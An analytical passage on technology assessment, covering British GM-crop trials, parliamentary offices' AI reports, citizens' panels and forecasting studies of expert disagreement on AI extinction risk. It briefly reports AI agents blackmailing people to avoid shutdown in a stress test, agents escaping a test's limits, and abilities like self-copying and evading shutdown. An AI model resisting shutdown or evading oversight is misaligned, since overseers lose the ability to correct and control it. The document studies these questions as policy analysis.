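"GM Nation?" held several hundred open meetings in the summer of 2003 and drew over 20,000 people, most of them critical or sceptical of GM crops. An industry coalition said that activists had hijacked it. Levidow cites academics who reply that people with strong views are also members of the public, and that they had no other official place to discuss the wider issues. Those are good reasons to listen to them, but they don't justify treating a self-selected turnout as a measure of national opinion.

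The organisers tried to correct for this with focus groups, screening candidates to exclude people who had been active on the issue. Each group met twice, about two weeks apart, so that members could read about and discuss the subject in between. The debate's steering board reported that as these people learned more, their attitudes hardened and most of their doubts grew, although they also became more willing to accept some benefits, for instance in medicine or for poor countries.

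This counts against the view that opposition comes from ignorance, which the sponsors of the 1994 conference seem to have held, but the evidence is fairly weak. The groups were small, and there was no comparison group to show whether two weeks of ordinary news would have had the same effect. The reading material mattered too. It included opposing views, but the organisers had removed the names of the people and organisations who held them. Levidow notes that people often judge a claim by its source, so the participants lacked information they would normally use.

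The GM Science Review was closer to a shared baseline. The government's chief scientific adviser, David King, chaired its panel, and the organisers asked campaign groups to suggest scientists who could represent their views. The panel surveyed published research and assessed crops and risks separately rather than giving a single verdict on whether GM crops were safe. It thought the crops then on the market were very unlikely to harm human health. It was more concerned that herbicide-tolerant crops might harm farm wildlife, and it listed gaps in knowledge that mattered for future crops.

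Critics and supporters had therefore worked on the same document, which the Berlin organisers had failed to achieve. The wider parties did not necessarily accept it, and could accurately quote it for opposing purposes, with campaigners citing the gaps and companies the absence of proven harm. The review narrowed the dispute mainly by identifying farmland wildlife as the most pressing question, which researchers had already spent several years testing in the field.

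### The farm-scale trials

The trials tested whether weed control in herbicide-tolerant crops was better or worse for wildlife than farmers' existing methods. Conservation agencies had warned that very effective weedkillers would leave farmland birds and insects with less to eat. In 1999 the industry and the government agreed that nobody would grow these crops commercially until the trials were over.

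For each crop, researchers split about 60 fields in two and sowed one half with the GM variety and the other with a conventional one. The farmer managed the weeds in each half to suit the variety grown there, and the researchers then counted weeds, seeds and insects in both. Soil, weather and the farmer's skill were much the same for both halves, so they could not easily explain a difference.

The results for the three spring-sown crops appeared in October 2003 in the *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society*, too late for "GM Nation?", which had ended in July. In beet and oilseed rape, the GM halves had fewer weeds, weed seeds and butterflies. In maize, the GM halves had more weeds and more of some insects. The researchers attributed the differences to the herbicides and the timing of the spraying, not to the genetic modification itself.

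The beet result shows how a field test can check experts' reasoning. The Berlin organisers had reasoned that switching to nonselective herbicides should make no further difference to the plants in conventional beet fields, because growers already kept those fields almost free of weeds. In the British fields, the switch did make a difference. German farming may have differed enough to explain this, but the Berlin participants had only calculations and expert judgement to rely on.

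The government's advisory committee on GM releases considered the results and advised in January 2004 that growing the beet and rape in this way would harm wildlife, but growing the maize would not. On 9 March the environment secretary, Margaret Beckett, followed this advice and rejected both a general ban and a general approval. Britain would oppose commercial growing of the beet and rape, and would accept the maize provided farmers managed it as they had in the trials or in another way that did no harm.

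The maize result was weakened by the fact that most farmers in the trials had sprayed their conventional maize with atrazine, a powerful weedkiller that the European Union decided to withdraw just as the results came out. The GM maize might have looked good only because atrazine was so harsh. A committee of MPs objected to approving the crop on this basis. A new analysis of the fields where farmers had not used atrazine or its close relatives suggested that the GM maize's advantage would shrink but probably not disappear. At the end of March, Bayer, which owned the maize, gave up its plans to sell it in Britain, saying that the government's conditions made it uneconomic.

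The trials have the best record of any procedure in this dispute for getting their findings used. The government treated the three crops differently because the evidence about them differed, and it probably would not have separated maize from beet and rape without the trials. The trials also narrowed the factual question, because after October 2003 it was difficult to maintain that herbicide-tolerant crops were always good or always bad for farmland wildlife. The findings were only partly accepted. Opponents of GM crops welcomed those on beet and rape but disputed the one on maize, while the industry stressed that different spraying could leave more weeds for wildlife. But both sides argued from the same data, which the parties in Berlin had stopped doing.

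### Does more science prolong a dispute?

Daniel Sarewitz, an American scholar of science policy, argues in *How Science Makes Environmental Controversies Worse* (2004) that the usual trouble in such quarrels is too many sound facts rather than too few. Nature is complicated, and each scientific discipline studies a part of it with its own methods, so a party to a dispute can usually find respectable research that supports what it already wants.

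Sarewitz also thinks that scientists' values tend to go with their disciplines. A molecular geneticist, who is used to controlling what a gene does, may see a GM crop as a precise improvement, while an ecologist who studies how species interact in the open may see an experiment that nobody can reverse. Both can be good scientists, and more research by both will give each side more to cite. It will also turn up new uncertainties, which give politicians a reason to wait for further studies when the real obstacle is a conflict of values. Sarewitz imagines handing the disputed Florida vote in the American presidential election of 2000 to scientists. They could have studied voting machines and ballots for years, while partisans attacked every method that favoured the other candidate. Sarewitz advises settling the conflict of values through politics first, then using science to pursue the chosen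 goal and check progress towards it.

The Berlin assessment supports much of Sarewitz's argument. Gill complained in 1993 that the groups could object only by pointing to risks, so every political disagreement became a request for more research. Each question then split into smaller ones, with no rule for when to stop, until one side ran out of time or money. But the scientists did not simply collect facts that suited them. The claim about transposons failed on evidence that its own defenders had chosen, and Gill later gave up part of the case for special risks. Sarewitz's argument better explains why the losers continued the larger dispute than why they lost the narrower point.

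The field trials led fairly quickly to a decision, which makes them look like a counterexample. This was largely because several things had been settled before anyone knew the results. Government and industry had agreed to wait for the trials, the researchers had published what they would measure, and the government had accepted that a loss of weeds and insects on farmland would count as harm. That last point is a value judgement, and it was still open in 1993. The Berlin organisers noted that fewer weed seeds in the soil would seem to be an advantage from a farmer's point of view. If the British parties had still been arguing about whether weeds were worth keeping, each side would have found support in the same results.

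To this extent the trials support Sarewitz's advice, because the science was useful once people had agreed what it was for. The trials fit less well with the stronger reading of his title, that research generally makes controversies worse, because people could not have learned through negotiation alone that the maize and the beet would give opposite results.

The agreement also covered only part of the dispute. Many campaigners had never accepted the trials as a test of whether Britain should grow GM crops, and the results could not show who would control the seed supply or whether organic farming would be better than either. The parties had agreed to compare the new crops with current practice, but had not agreed what to do if that practice changed, as it did when atrazine was withdrawn.

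## Parliamentary assessment offices and citizens' panels turn to AI, 1995 to 2026

When Congress closed OTA in 1995, several European parliaments already had assessment offices. ITAS, a technology assessment institute in Karlsruhe, dates the French office to 1983, the Dutch to 1986 and the British to 1989. Germany's followed in 1990. All four still exist, and they differ mainly in who does the assessing.

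In France, the deputies and senators who make up the parliamentary office, OPECST, carry out the assessments themselves. The office appoints a few of them as rapporteurs on each subject to question the experts and present a report to their colleagues. Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) has a small staff who write short briefings for MPs and peers. The German parliament contracts its assessments out to ITAS.

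The Dutch office, the Rathenau Instituut, is independent. According to its annual report, *Jaarverslag 2025* (2026), it uses research and public dialogue to give society a voice, and it also studies the Dutch science system. STOA, a panel of members of the European Parliament, oversees studies by outside researchers. EPTA reports that the panel grew from 15 members to 24.

### What keeps an office open

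An office's survival is not guaranteed by either putting politicians in charge or keeping them out. OTA had twelve members of Congress on its board, while the Danish Board of Technology excluded politicians, and neither arrangement saved the office. The Flemish parliament's institute was listed as an EPTA member in 2012 but closed soon afterwards. Italy's Chamber of Deputies set up an assessment committee in 1997, but it is not among the twelve current members in EPTA's *Organisational rules*.

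The offices that lasted seem to have given more politicians a reason to keep them. A French member who writes a report for OPECST gains a specialist subject and some publicity. The three rapporteurs on its 2024 AI report came from the far right, the centre right and the Socialists. The governing bodies of both chambers had jointly requested the report, a procedure that the office's president called rare (OPECST, *Compte rendu*, 2024). POST reaches members by publishing often on whatever Parliament might be discussing, and its online archive holds roughly 1,100 items on subjects from vapes to hydrogen pipelines.

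This is a guess from a few cases, and chance played a part in at least one, since OTA closed on a tied vote. But it fits the Danish case, where parliament's demand for the Board's work had fallen.

### Congress gives the work to its auditor

Congress's auditor, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO), took up technology assessment in 2002, and the Congressional Research Service counts 16 assessments by 2019. In January 2019, GAO created a dedicated science and technology team. According to GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025), the team grew from 49 people to a projected 175 in 2025, more than the 143 the law had allowed OTA. It published 32 assessments in about six years, though its staff also carry out audits.

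GAO has addressed several complaints about OTA. An ordinary member of Congress could not ask OTA for an assessment. GAO now sends senior officials as "ambassadors" to members who do not lead a committee, and it gave more than 90 quick consultations in 2024, some of them within a day. It also publishes two-page notes that take about three months to produce. GAO often starts an assessment on its own initiative to serve several committees at once. A 2023 assessment of fusion energy, for example, was meant for four committees and eight other interested members.

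GAO has no equivalent of OTA's bipartisan board, so no group of politicians has a stake in defending a GAO assessment if someone attacks it. But GAO's assessment team is probably harder to abolish, because it belongs to an agency that Congress needs for audits.

GAO says it has "substantially closed" the gaps that a 2019 review found in Congress's scientific advice, but it was reporting to the committees that set its budget and so had an interest in giving that answer. Some members of Congress evidently disagree, since they are preparing a bill to bring OTA back.

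### What the offices have published on AI

Most of the assessment offices' recent work on AI covers existing uses and effects. POST's *Artificial intelligence (AI) and employment* (2025) looks at job opportunities and working conditions. Fifteen POST briefings from May to July 2026 include one on software that estimates a person's age from a photograph and one on using AI to withstand cyberattacks. In May 2026, GAO published a method for assessing how competitive the United States is in AI. These subjects are reasonable for legislators but have little to do with the forecasts that people like Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy disagree about.

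GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is a full assessment of generative AI, which produces text and images. Democratic senators Edward Markey and Gary Peters requested it nearly two years earlier, according to Markey's office in *Senator Markey Applauds GAO's Report* (2025). GAO took about as long to produce it as OTA would have.

The assessment cites International Energy Agency figures showing that data centres used about 4 per cent of US electricity in 2022, a share the agency thought could reach 6 per cent in 2026. It also found that how much of this use is due to generative AI is unclear, and that companies generally do not report the details of their energy and water use. Anyone on either side who gives a confident figure is therefore largely guessing.

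GAO is much less definite about harm to people. It says definitive statements about the risks are difficult because the technology changes quickly and developers keep some key technical information to themselves. One of its policy options is to encourage companies to disclose more about their models and energy use, though it expects some to object that the information is proprietary. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, lists the five risks GAO highlighted: lack of accountability, unintentional bias, unsafe systems, poor cybersecurity and lack of data privacy. Loss of control is not among them. GAO's examples of unsafe systems are ones that give inaccurate information, produce undesirable content or help malicious users.

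GAO came closer to the subject that September in its two-page *AI Agents* (2025). Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, and GAO warned that their mistakes could go unnoticed without enough oversight. It mentioned a test in which agents tried to blackmail people to avoid being shut down, and asked, without answering, what kind of monitoring could detect such behaviour. GAO also cited a study in which the best agent completed only about 30 per cent of its software tasks unaided. Seven months later, the head of a French AI laboratory told OPECST that coding agents had transformed software development within a year. An office that needs two years for a full assessment will struggle to keep such figures current.

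The Norwegian Board of Technology, which advises Norway's parliament, addressed the most speculative part of the debate in *Superintelligence, power and human rights*, a joint report with the country's human rights institution. The report describes four scenarios for 2030 in which superintelligence exists. Companies control it in one, states in another, global institutions in a third, and everyone and no one in the fourth.

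The report defines superintelligence as machine intelligence that surpasses human capabilities. It notes disagreement over how far humans could keep control of such a system but does not try to judge who is right. It says there is broad consensus that control is crucial because losing it could be so harmful, and asks who should have it. People's rights would depend on the terms of a contract if companies had control, while a state with control might become too powerful for a democracy.

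Someone who thinks superintelligence will never arrive could accept all of this as conditional claims. That makes the report easy to agree with, but it doesn't help resolve the dispute over the forecast. The scenarios are more useful for showing that two people who both want "control" may disagree sharply about who should have it.

### Loss of control in two parliaments

The House of Lords Library, which is separate from POST, addressed loss of control more directly in a briefing for a debate on 8 January 2026. It distinguished passive loss of control, in which people stop supervising AI properly, from active loss of control, in which an AI system undermines their efforts to supervise it. According to the briefing, experts agreed that current systems could not undermine human control, although some systems had begun to show rudimentary forms of the abilities needed to do so. The experts disagreed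 about when, if ever, active loss of control would become a significant risk.

The briefing also mentions AI models that resorted to blackmail, apparently in the same study that GAO cited, but adds that this happened in a stress test set in a hypothetical company. A baseline that left out that detail would lose credibility with sceptics.

Of these documents, the January briefing comes closest to a shared baseline on loss of control, though it summarises other people's reports and gives no probabilities. In July, several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee raised the incident with the minister for AI in a September letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). Escaping a test is different from undermining human control in general, but anyone who quotes the briefing now has to explain the difference.

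At a hearing on 2 April 2026, recorded in OPECST's *Compte rendu n° 222* (2026), the French deputy Alexandre Sabatou recalled what two witnesses had told the office in 2024. LeCun had expected progress to slow, as when someone digging hits a layer of granite. Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, had thought that artificial general intelligence might come very soon. Sabatou asked the experts at the hearing whether progress would reach a ceiling.

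Patrick Pérez, the laboratory head who described the coding agents, said that in some fields language models had gone from primary school to university level in a year. Jean Ponce, a computer scientist who had worked with LeCun, replied that going further would require new inventions, and that only public research could be relied on to pursue them over the long term. Pérez's account of past progress and Ponce's view of what further progress requires could both be right without settling the forecast. In their opening statements, neither man gave a date or named a result that would show that LeCun or Bengio was wrong.

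The office can be much more decisive when it has studies to weigh. Four weeks later it considered a note on acetamiprid, an insecticide that France bans but the rest of the European Union allows. In OPECST's *Compte rendu n° 223* (2026), the two rapporteurs assessed each suspected effect separately. They found worrying signs that the chemical harms the developing nervous system, but only limited data on cancer, with a single study suggesting a link to liver cancer in humans. They also explained that the human evidence is observational because controlled experiments on people would be unethical. Nobody has comparable studies on whether people would lose control of an AI system that does not exist yet.

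Rival parties have shown little sign of accepting any of the AI documents as a starting point. Markey applauded GAO's report, but he had asked for it. In the Netherlands, the Rathenau Instituut found that trust in science had risen in recent years, but that the group with low trust had also grown. This suggests that an assessment could be sound and well received by most people and still face more opponents who dismiss it without considering it.

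The offices have also done little to narrow the disagreement, since they mostly report the range of opinion without making the parties answer each other. Their effect on decisions is hard to trace. EPTA notes that European legislation seldom cites STOA's studies and that politicians consult many sources, so STOA still has no objective way to measure its influence. The Lords Library's briefing was relevant to the January debate, but short debates do not end in a vote, and the government had not yet published any AI safety legislation.

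### Citizens' panels on AI

In autumn 2023, the British campaign group Connected by Data recruited eleven people by lottery for a People's Panel on AI. They attended public events around the government's AI Safety Summit, questioned speakers, and recommended a global body to govern AI and a British system that put citizens at the centre of decisions. The panel was even smaller than a Danish one, and it reported at the end of the week of the summit, after governments had signed the summit's declaration.

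Belgium organised a larger panel while it held the presidency of the Council of the European Union in 2024. Sixty randomly selected citizens met over three weekends between February and April and wrote a joint vision of how Europe should handle AI. Negotiators had already agreed on the EU's AI Act in December 2023, so the panel could hardly change the law's text, though it could influence how officials applied it.

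A deliberative poll involves many more people. Organisers survey a large sample, have participants discuss balanced material in small groups and question experts, then survey them again. In October 2023, Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran one with Meta for 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. By the end, most participants in each country thought AI had had a positive impact. Most also accepted chatbots that behave like humans, as long as users know they are talking to an AI.

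A sample that size is a far better guide to public opinion than eleven or sixty people, and people surveyed individually face no pressure to agree on a joint text. But the questions were about what chatbots should be allowed to do, which suited a company deciding how to design them.

None of the three exercises required experts who disagreed about AI to resolve their disagreements. The British and Belgian panels, like the French panel on modified crops, produced mainly recommendations rather than findings. The poll measured how participants' opinions changed, but not whether rival factual claims converged. The poll had the clearest route to a decision because Meta was a partner and controlled its own products, though this does not show that the poll changed their design.

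### Who changes their mind at a public event?

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people attended a book talk at Harvard by Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then put questions and counterarguments to him for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers 89 people gave in identical anonymous surveys before and after the event.

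The main question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, if companies could develop it largely unimpeded. People chose from seven ranges. The median answer rose from the 40–60 per cent range to the 60–80 per cent range, and the mean, taking the middle of each range, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Most people, 61 per cent, did not change their answer at all. The shifts depended on how much people said they already knew:

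| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

(The remaining person had heard nothing about the subject before.) Only two of the self-described experts moved, so their downward shift could easily be due to chance. The general pattern is clearer, although it comes from a single evening.

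The study has no control group, and people who choose to attend a talk with that title are not typical. Before the talk, 93 per cent of them agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, while 70 per cent of American voters agreed with the same sentence in a 2023 poll. The speaker and the interviewer also wrote the paper. They acknowledge most of these limits, and also that attendees may have felt some pressure to agree with the talk.

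Kestin and Soares note that people whose estimates changed also tended to become more confident, and take this as a sign that these people had really updated their beliefs. They may be right, but a persuasive one-sided talk would have the same effect. Newcomers have heard fewer counterarguments, so they might have moved just as far in the other direction if LeCun had been the speaker. A second event with a sceptic as the speaker would be a simple way to test this.

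The audience's estimates also diverged by level of knowledge. People who knew a lot about the subject and people who knew little gave similar estimates before the event, but afterwards those who knew less gave higher ones. An organiser who wanted a shared baseline would need to check whether discussion reduces the differences between people, because the average can rise while individual estimates move further apart.

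A randomised experiment gives better evidence about cause. Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv assigned more than 1,500 workers to either a human manager or an "AI boss", according to King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026). Weeks later, they surveyed the workers about using AI in government decisions. Having an AI boss had made little difference to the workers' views, but factual information about the technology changed them significantly. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to inform the public, though information can change opinions without bringing opponents closer to agreement.

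## Experiments in narrowing expert disagreement about AI risk, 2022 to 2026

The parliamentary offices and citizens' panels mostly recorded what experts thought about AI, without making the experts answer one another. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, has tried to make them do so. It asks people who disagree about AI to put probabilities on their beliefs, argue with the other side, and then give new probabilities. The experiments were designed to record what each side believed before and after the argument, which earlier attempts to settle technological disputes seldom did.

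### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022 the Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 participants, as it recounts in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Some were experts in a relevant field, such as AI or pandemics, and others were superforecasters, generalists with a measured record of accurate forecasts. The organisers rewarded accuracy and persuasive argument.

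The median AI expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12 per cent and the chance of extinction at 3 per cent. A catastrophe meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median superforecaster put these chances at 2.13 and 0.38 per cent. Neither group persuaded the other much, although they often agreed about what AI would do in the near future.

By mid-2025, 38 of the short-range questions had answers, and the two groups had done about equally well overall. But both had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Superforecasters had expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts in 2030. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

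This is a reason to trust superforecasters less about AI, though it is only weak evidence about extinction. Someone whose forecast about a mathematics contest was off by ten years can still be right that people will survive the century. Superforecasters also earned their reputation mainly on geopolitical questions that resolved within two years, so nobody knows how good they are at forecasting 2100.

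### Eight weeks of argument in 2023

Some readers thought the tournament had not given participants a fair chance to persuade each other. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about extinction before, and had to absorb them while working on a dozen other questions. So in April and May 2023 the Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out what would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reported the results, and a journal version followed in December 2025.

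They recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the risk of extinction below 1 per cent in the tournament and had explained their reasons well. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study, recommended many of them.

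The participants argued on a private forum for eight weeks. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with someone from the other side, usually with a moderator. The two had to summarise each other's views, then looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their estimates. The main forecast was the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

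| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median hours worked | 80 | 31 |
| Median forecast before | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median forecast after | 0.12% | 20% |
| Mean forecast before | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| Mean forecast after | 0.46% | 23.8% |

The difference between the medians fell from 24.9 to 19.9 percentage points, nearly all of it because six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. But three of the six said they did so because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously than they had expected. GPT-4 had just come out, and some of the movement would probably have happened without the study. Some sceptics raised their forecasts and others lowered them, so their median rose while their mean fell.

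The study also treated the two sides unequally. The sceptics were given readings on AI risk and three question-and-answer sessions with people who worked on it, while the concerned group got nothing comparable from sceptics. This made the study a better test of whether the standard arguments for concern persuade sceptics, and after 80 hours the median sceptic's estimate had moved by 0.02 percentage points. However, the organisers had chosen sceptics who had already kept their views through one tournament. At the Harvard talk in 2026, newcomers changed their views a good deal, much more than people who knew the subject well.

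Small changes of mind may be normal in adversarial collaboration. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had taken part in such projects. When asked whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, about 34 per cent said yes, 24 per cent said no, and 41 per cent said it was complicated. Some of those scholars had run studies together and could look at the results, but disagreements about the year 2100 cannot be tested that way.

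### Why the gap survived

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations. The simplest was that the two sides had not listened to or understood each other. The researchers found moderate evidence against this, because each side could list the other's best arguments in much the same terms the other side used. Both sides said, for example, that the sceptics' case rested on the difficulty of killing everyone and on how many things would have to go wrong.

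A reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study noticed that the concerned group's own list began with the claim that *survival* requires many things to go right, and that the sceptics' version of the list left this out. The omission matters because extinction is unlikely if it requires ten separate failures, but likely if survival requires ten separate successes. Two people who differ on which of these is true could understand every other argument and still disagree widely about the risk.

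The researchers' second hypothesis was that the groups disagreed because they expected different things to happen by 2030. Differences in these expectations explained little of the gap, as the arithmetic below shows.

Expectations about the longer term explained more of the disagreement. Both groups thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields (90 per cent for the median sceptic, 88 per cent for the median concerned participant). They disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines the future. The median concerned participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450. Sceptics expected that many tasks would still need people, that robotics would progress slowly, and that there would be some reluctance to deploy the most powerful systems. They also doubted that an AI would develop goals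 that gave it a reason to kill everyone.

The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The median sceptic gave a 30 per cent chance, and the median concerned participant 40 per cent, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make most people's lives miserable. The concerned group expected most of this danger before 2100, while the sceptics spread it over the centuries. The forecasts were closer partly because the question covered more than extinction, and sceptics found misery under an AI-run surveillance state far easier to imagine. A 30 per cent estimate is still surprising from people called sceptics, and several of them objected to the label. One wrote that "a 1% risk is a high risk".

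The last hypothesis was that the groups see the world differently in ways that have little to do with AI. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while concerned participants started from the many large mammals that died out after humans arrived. Concerned participants were also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, whereas sceptics wanted demonstrations. Another reader of the summary suggested a less psychological reason for this difference. Anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why it will happen, which takes several steps, while someone who expects no break can point to the record. Researchers could test which explanation is right by checking whether the same people trust long arguments on other subjects.

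*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, a short paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), suggests that the numbers themselves may be misleading. It describes a die known to have a star on at least one side and at most four. Someone who counts only the known star will put the chance of rolling a star at one in six, and someone who counts every side that might have one will put it at four in six, though both know the same things about the die. The sceptics' demand for demonstrations resembles the first way of counting, and the concerned group's attention to what nobody has ruled out resembles the second. If so, part of the gap between the groups comes from ignorance that a single probability cannot express. This can hardly explain the whole gap, because the participants also disagreed about definite events, such as whether the world economy would grow by more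 than 15 per cent in some year before 2070.

These results fit Koçak and colleagues' analysis of Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, who agree about the present state of AI but disagree about causes and forecasts. In both studies, the disputed premises concern what very capable AI would do and whether society would react in time.

### When a test can bring two people together

A crux can matter a great deal to two people without its answer reducing their disagreement. For at least half the participants in each group, Rosenberg and colleagues found a question whose answer was worth 5 to 10 per cent as much to them as knowing for certain whether AI would cause a catastrophe. They gave an example for each side, in which the person thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the answer is "yes". A concerned person who now puts the risk of catastrophe at 25 per cent would move to 6.2 per cent if the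 answer were "yes" and 29.7 per cent if it were "no". A sceptic who now puts it at 1 per cent would move to 3.37 per cent if the answer were "yes" and 0.41 per cent if it were "no".

Suppose that these two people face the same test:

| | Concerned person | Sceptic | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 25% | 1% | 24 points |
| If the answer is yes (20% likely) | 6.2% | 3.37% | 2.83 points |
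| If the answer is no (80% likely) | 29.7% | 0.41% | 29.29 points |

A "yes" would almost end their disagreement, cutting the gap to 2.83 points, but a "no" is four times as likely and would widen it to 29.29 points. The expected gap is 0.2 × 2.83 + 0.8 × 29.29, or 24 points, the same as the gap they started with.

If you expect new evidence to raise your estimate, you should raise it now. Your present estimate should therefore equal the average of the estimates you might hold later, weighted by how likely you think each one is. During the study, one of the sceptics realised that they saw an even chance of events in the next seven years changing their forecast, almost certainly upwards. They decided that the forecast was too low and multiplied it by ten.

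The general case takes only a little algebra. Let the concerned person's estimate be *a* now, *a*₁ after a "yes" and *a*₀ after a "no", and let *p* be the probability this person gives to a "yes". For the sceptic, use *b*, *b*₁, *b*₀ and *q*. Then:

*a* = *p* × *a*₁ + (1 − *p*) × *a*₀

*b* = *q* × *b*₁ + (1 − *q*) × *b*₀

If both give a "yes" the same probability, so that *p* = *q*, subtracting the second line from the first gives:

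*a* − *b* = *p* × (*a*₁ − *b*₁) + (1 − *p*) × (*a*₀ − *b*₀)

The left side is the gap today, and the right side is the expected gap after the test. (The expected gap is larger than today's if one of the answers would make the sceptic the more worried of the two.) So a test can be expected to narrow the gap only if the two sides predict its result differently.

When the two people predict the test result differently, each expects their own estimate to stay the same on average and the other person's to move. The concerned person expects the gap to shrink by (*p* − *q*) × (*b*₁ − *b*₀), which depends on how far the sceptic would move. The sceptic expects it to shrink by (*p* − *q*) × (*a*₁ − *a*₀). Both expect the test to narrow the gap if the concerned person thinks an alarming result is more likely than the sceptic does, and if such a result would raise both their estimates.

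Rosenberg and colleagues invented an example of a disagreement that one question could almost completely settle. Alice puts the risk of extinction at 1 per cent and Bob puts it at 40 per cent. Both would say 90 per cent if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030, and less than 1 per cent if it did not. They differ only because Alice gives such growth a 1 per cent chance and Bob gives it 44 per cent. They will agree by 2030, whether or not the growth happens.

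### How the researchers measured a crux

The study measured disagreement with a logarithmic score rather than in percentage points. This score heavily penalises a forecaster who gives a tiny probability to something that then happens. The disagreement between two people is what the first would gain in score by adopting the second's view if the second is right, plus what the second would gain by adopting the first's view if the first is right. This equals the difference between their probabilities multiplied by the difference between the logarithms of their odds. As a result, a sceptic's move from 1 per cent to 0.41 per cent changes the measured disagreement far more than a move of the same size near 25 per cent.

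The two sides' expected disagreement cannot fall on this measure either if both give the result the same probability. In the example with the 24-point gap, it would rise by about 30 per cent, because the more likely answer would make the sceptic much more certain.

When the two sides predicted the result differently, the researchers combined their predictions by taking the geometric mean of the odds, an average suited to quantities that people compare by ratio. This gives both sides equal weight, but it produces an expectation that neither holds.

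The participants and researchers proposed about 250 possible cruxes and collected forecasts on a few dozen of them. The crux that best brought the groups together was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can devise ways to copy themselves, acquire resources and evade being shut down "in the wild".

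The middle-ranked pair, called Blake and Yael in the study, began 22.7 percentage points apart. Blake, a sceptic, put the risk of catastrophe at 0.20 per cent, while Yael, who was concerned, put it at 22.9 per cent. Blake gave a "yes" a 15 per cent chance and would move to 0.22 per cent after a "yes" or 0.196 per cent after a "no". Yael gave a "yes" a 31.5 per cent chance and would move to 30.5 or 19.4 per cent. Their gap would therefore grow to about 30 points after a "yes" and shrink to about 19 after a "no".

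Pooling their odds gives a 22 per cent chance of a "yes" and an expected gap of about 21.7 points. The published figure is 21.48 points, which is 22.7 points less 5.35 per cent, the reduction on the logarithmic measure. On either figure, the study's best crux would remove about one point of the 22.7-point gap.

The formulas also show whose estimate would change. Blake's prediction gives an expected gap of 20.9 points, because Yael's estimate will probably have to fall. Yael's prediction leaves the gap at 22.7 points, because hardly anything would change Blake's estimate. The question would narrow the gap mainly if testers had found none of these abilities by 2030, since concerned people would then worry less. A "yes" would raise the median sceptic's estimate tenfold, to 1 per cent, but the median sceptic gave that answer only a 1 per cent chance. OpenAI's agents did escape the limits of a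 test in July 2026, but that incident alone does not answer the question, which requires an evaluator to find all three abilities.

### Why most of the other cruxes did worse

A test can narrow the gap only if the two sides' predictions differ, but that difference does not guarantee it will. The study's most divisive question was whether at least three of five named safety researchers would halve their own estimates of the risk by 2030. A concerned participant called Riley would have lowered an estimate of 30 per cent to 15 if they did and raised it to about 34 if they did not. Claire, a sceptic, would have kept the same estimate either way. Since both expected fewer than three of the researchers to halve their estimates, the gap was likely to widen.

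Both groups paid most attention to people like themselves. Of the questions due to resolve by 2030, the most informative for sceptics was whether superforecasters would become more worried, and for the concerned group it was whether AI safety researchers would become less worried. Deferring to people whose judgement you trust is often reasonable, but neither group's views will change if all its members wait for others on their side to change their minds first.

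The two groups' forecasts of economic growth differed widely, but growth was a poor test because participants disagreed about what it would imply for AI risk. The concerned group gave a 43 per cent chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 per cent in some year by 2070, and the sceptics gave 2 per cent. Ten of the 22 participants said such growth would raise their estimate of the risk, while eight said it would lower it, reasoning that AI which produces so much wealth must be fairly controllable. Public debate about whether AI will cause explosive growth may therefore do little to settle whether AI is dangerous.

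The wording of a question can also lead people to update on different events. Someone who expects dangerous AI may read "an AI resists being shut down" as a machine defying a government, while a sceptic may imagine a technicality that satisfies the wording.

The study cannot rule out that good cruxes exist. With 11 people in each group, the ranking of most questions depends a lot on chance. The researchers also asked about each crux separately, so they do not know how far a combination of answers would move people. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that people who disagree a lot probably won't find a single decisive question, because if there were one they would already disagree less. That is plausible but not inevitable, as the example of Alice and Bob shows. It depends on whether the disagreement is concentrated in one prediction or spread over many.

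### Opponents who could not find a near-term disagreement

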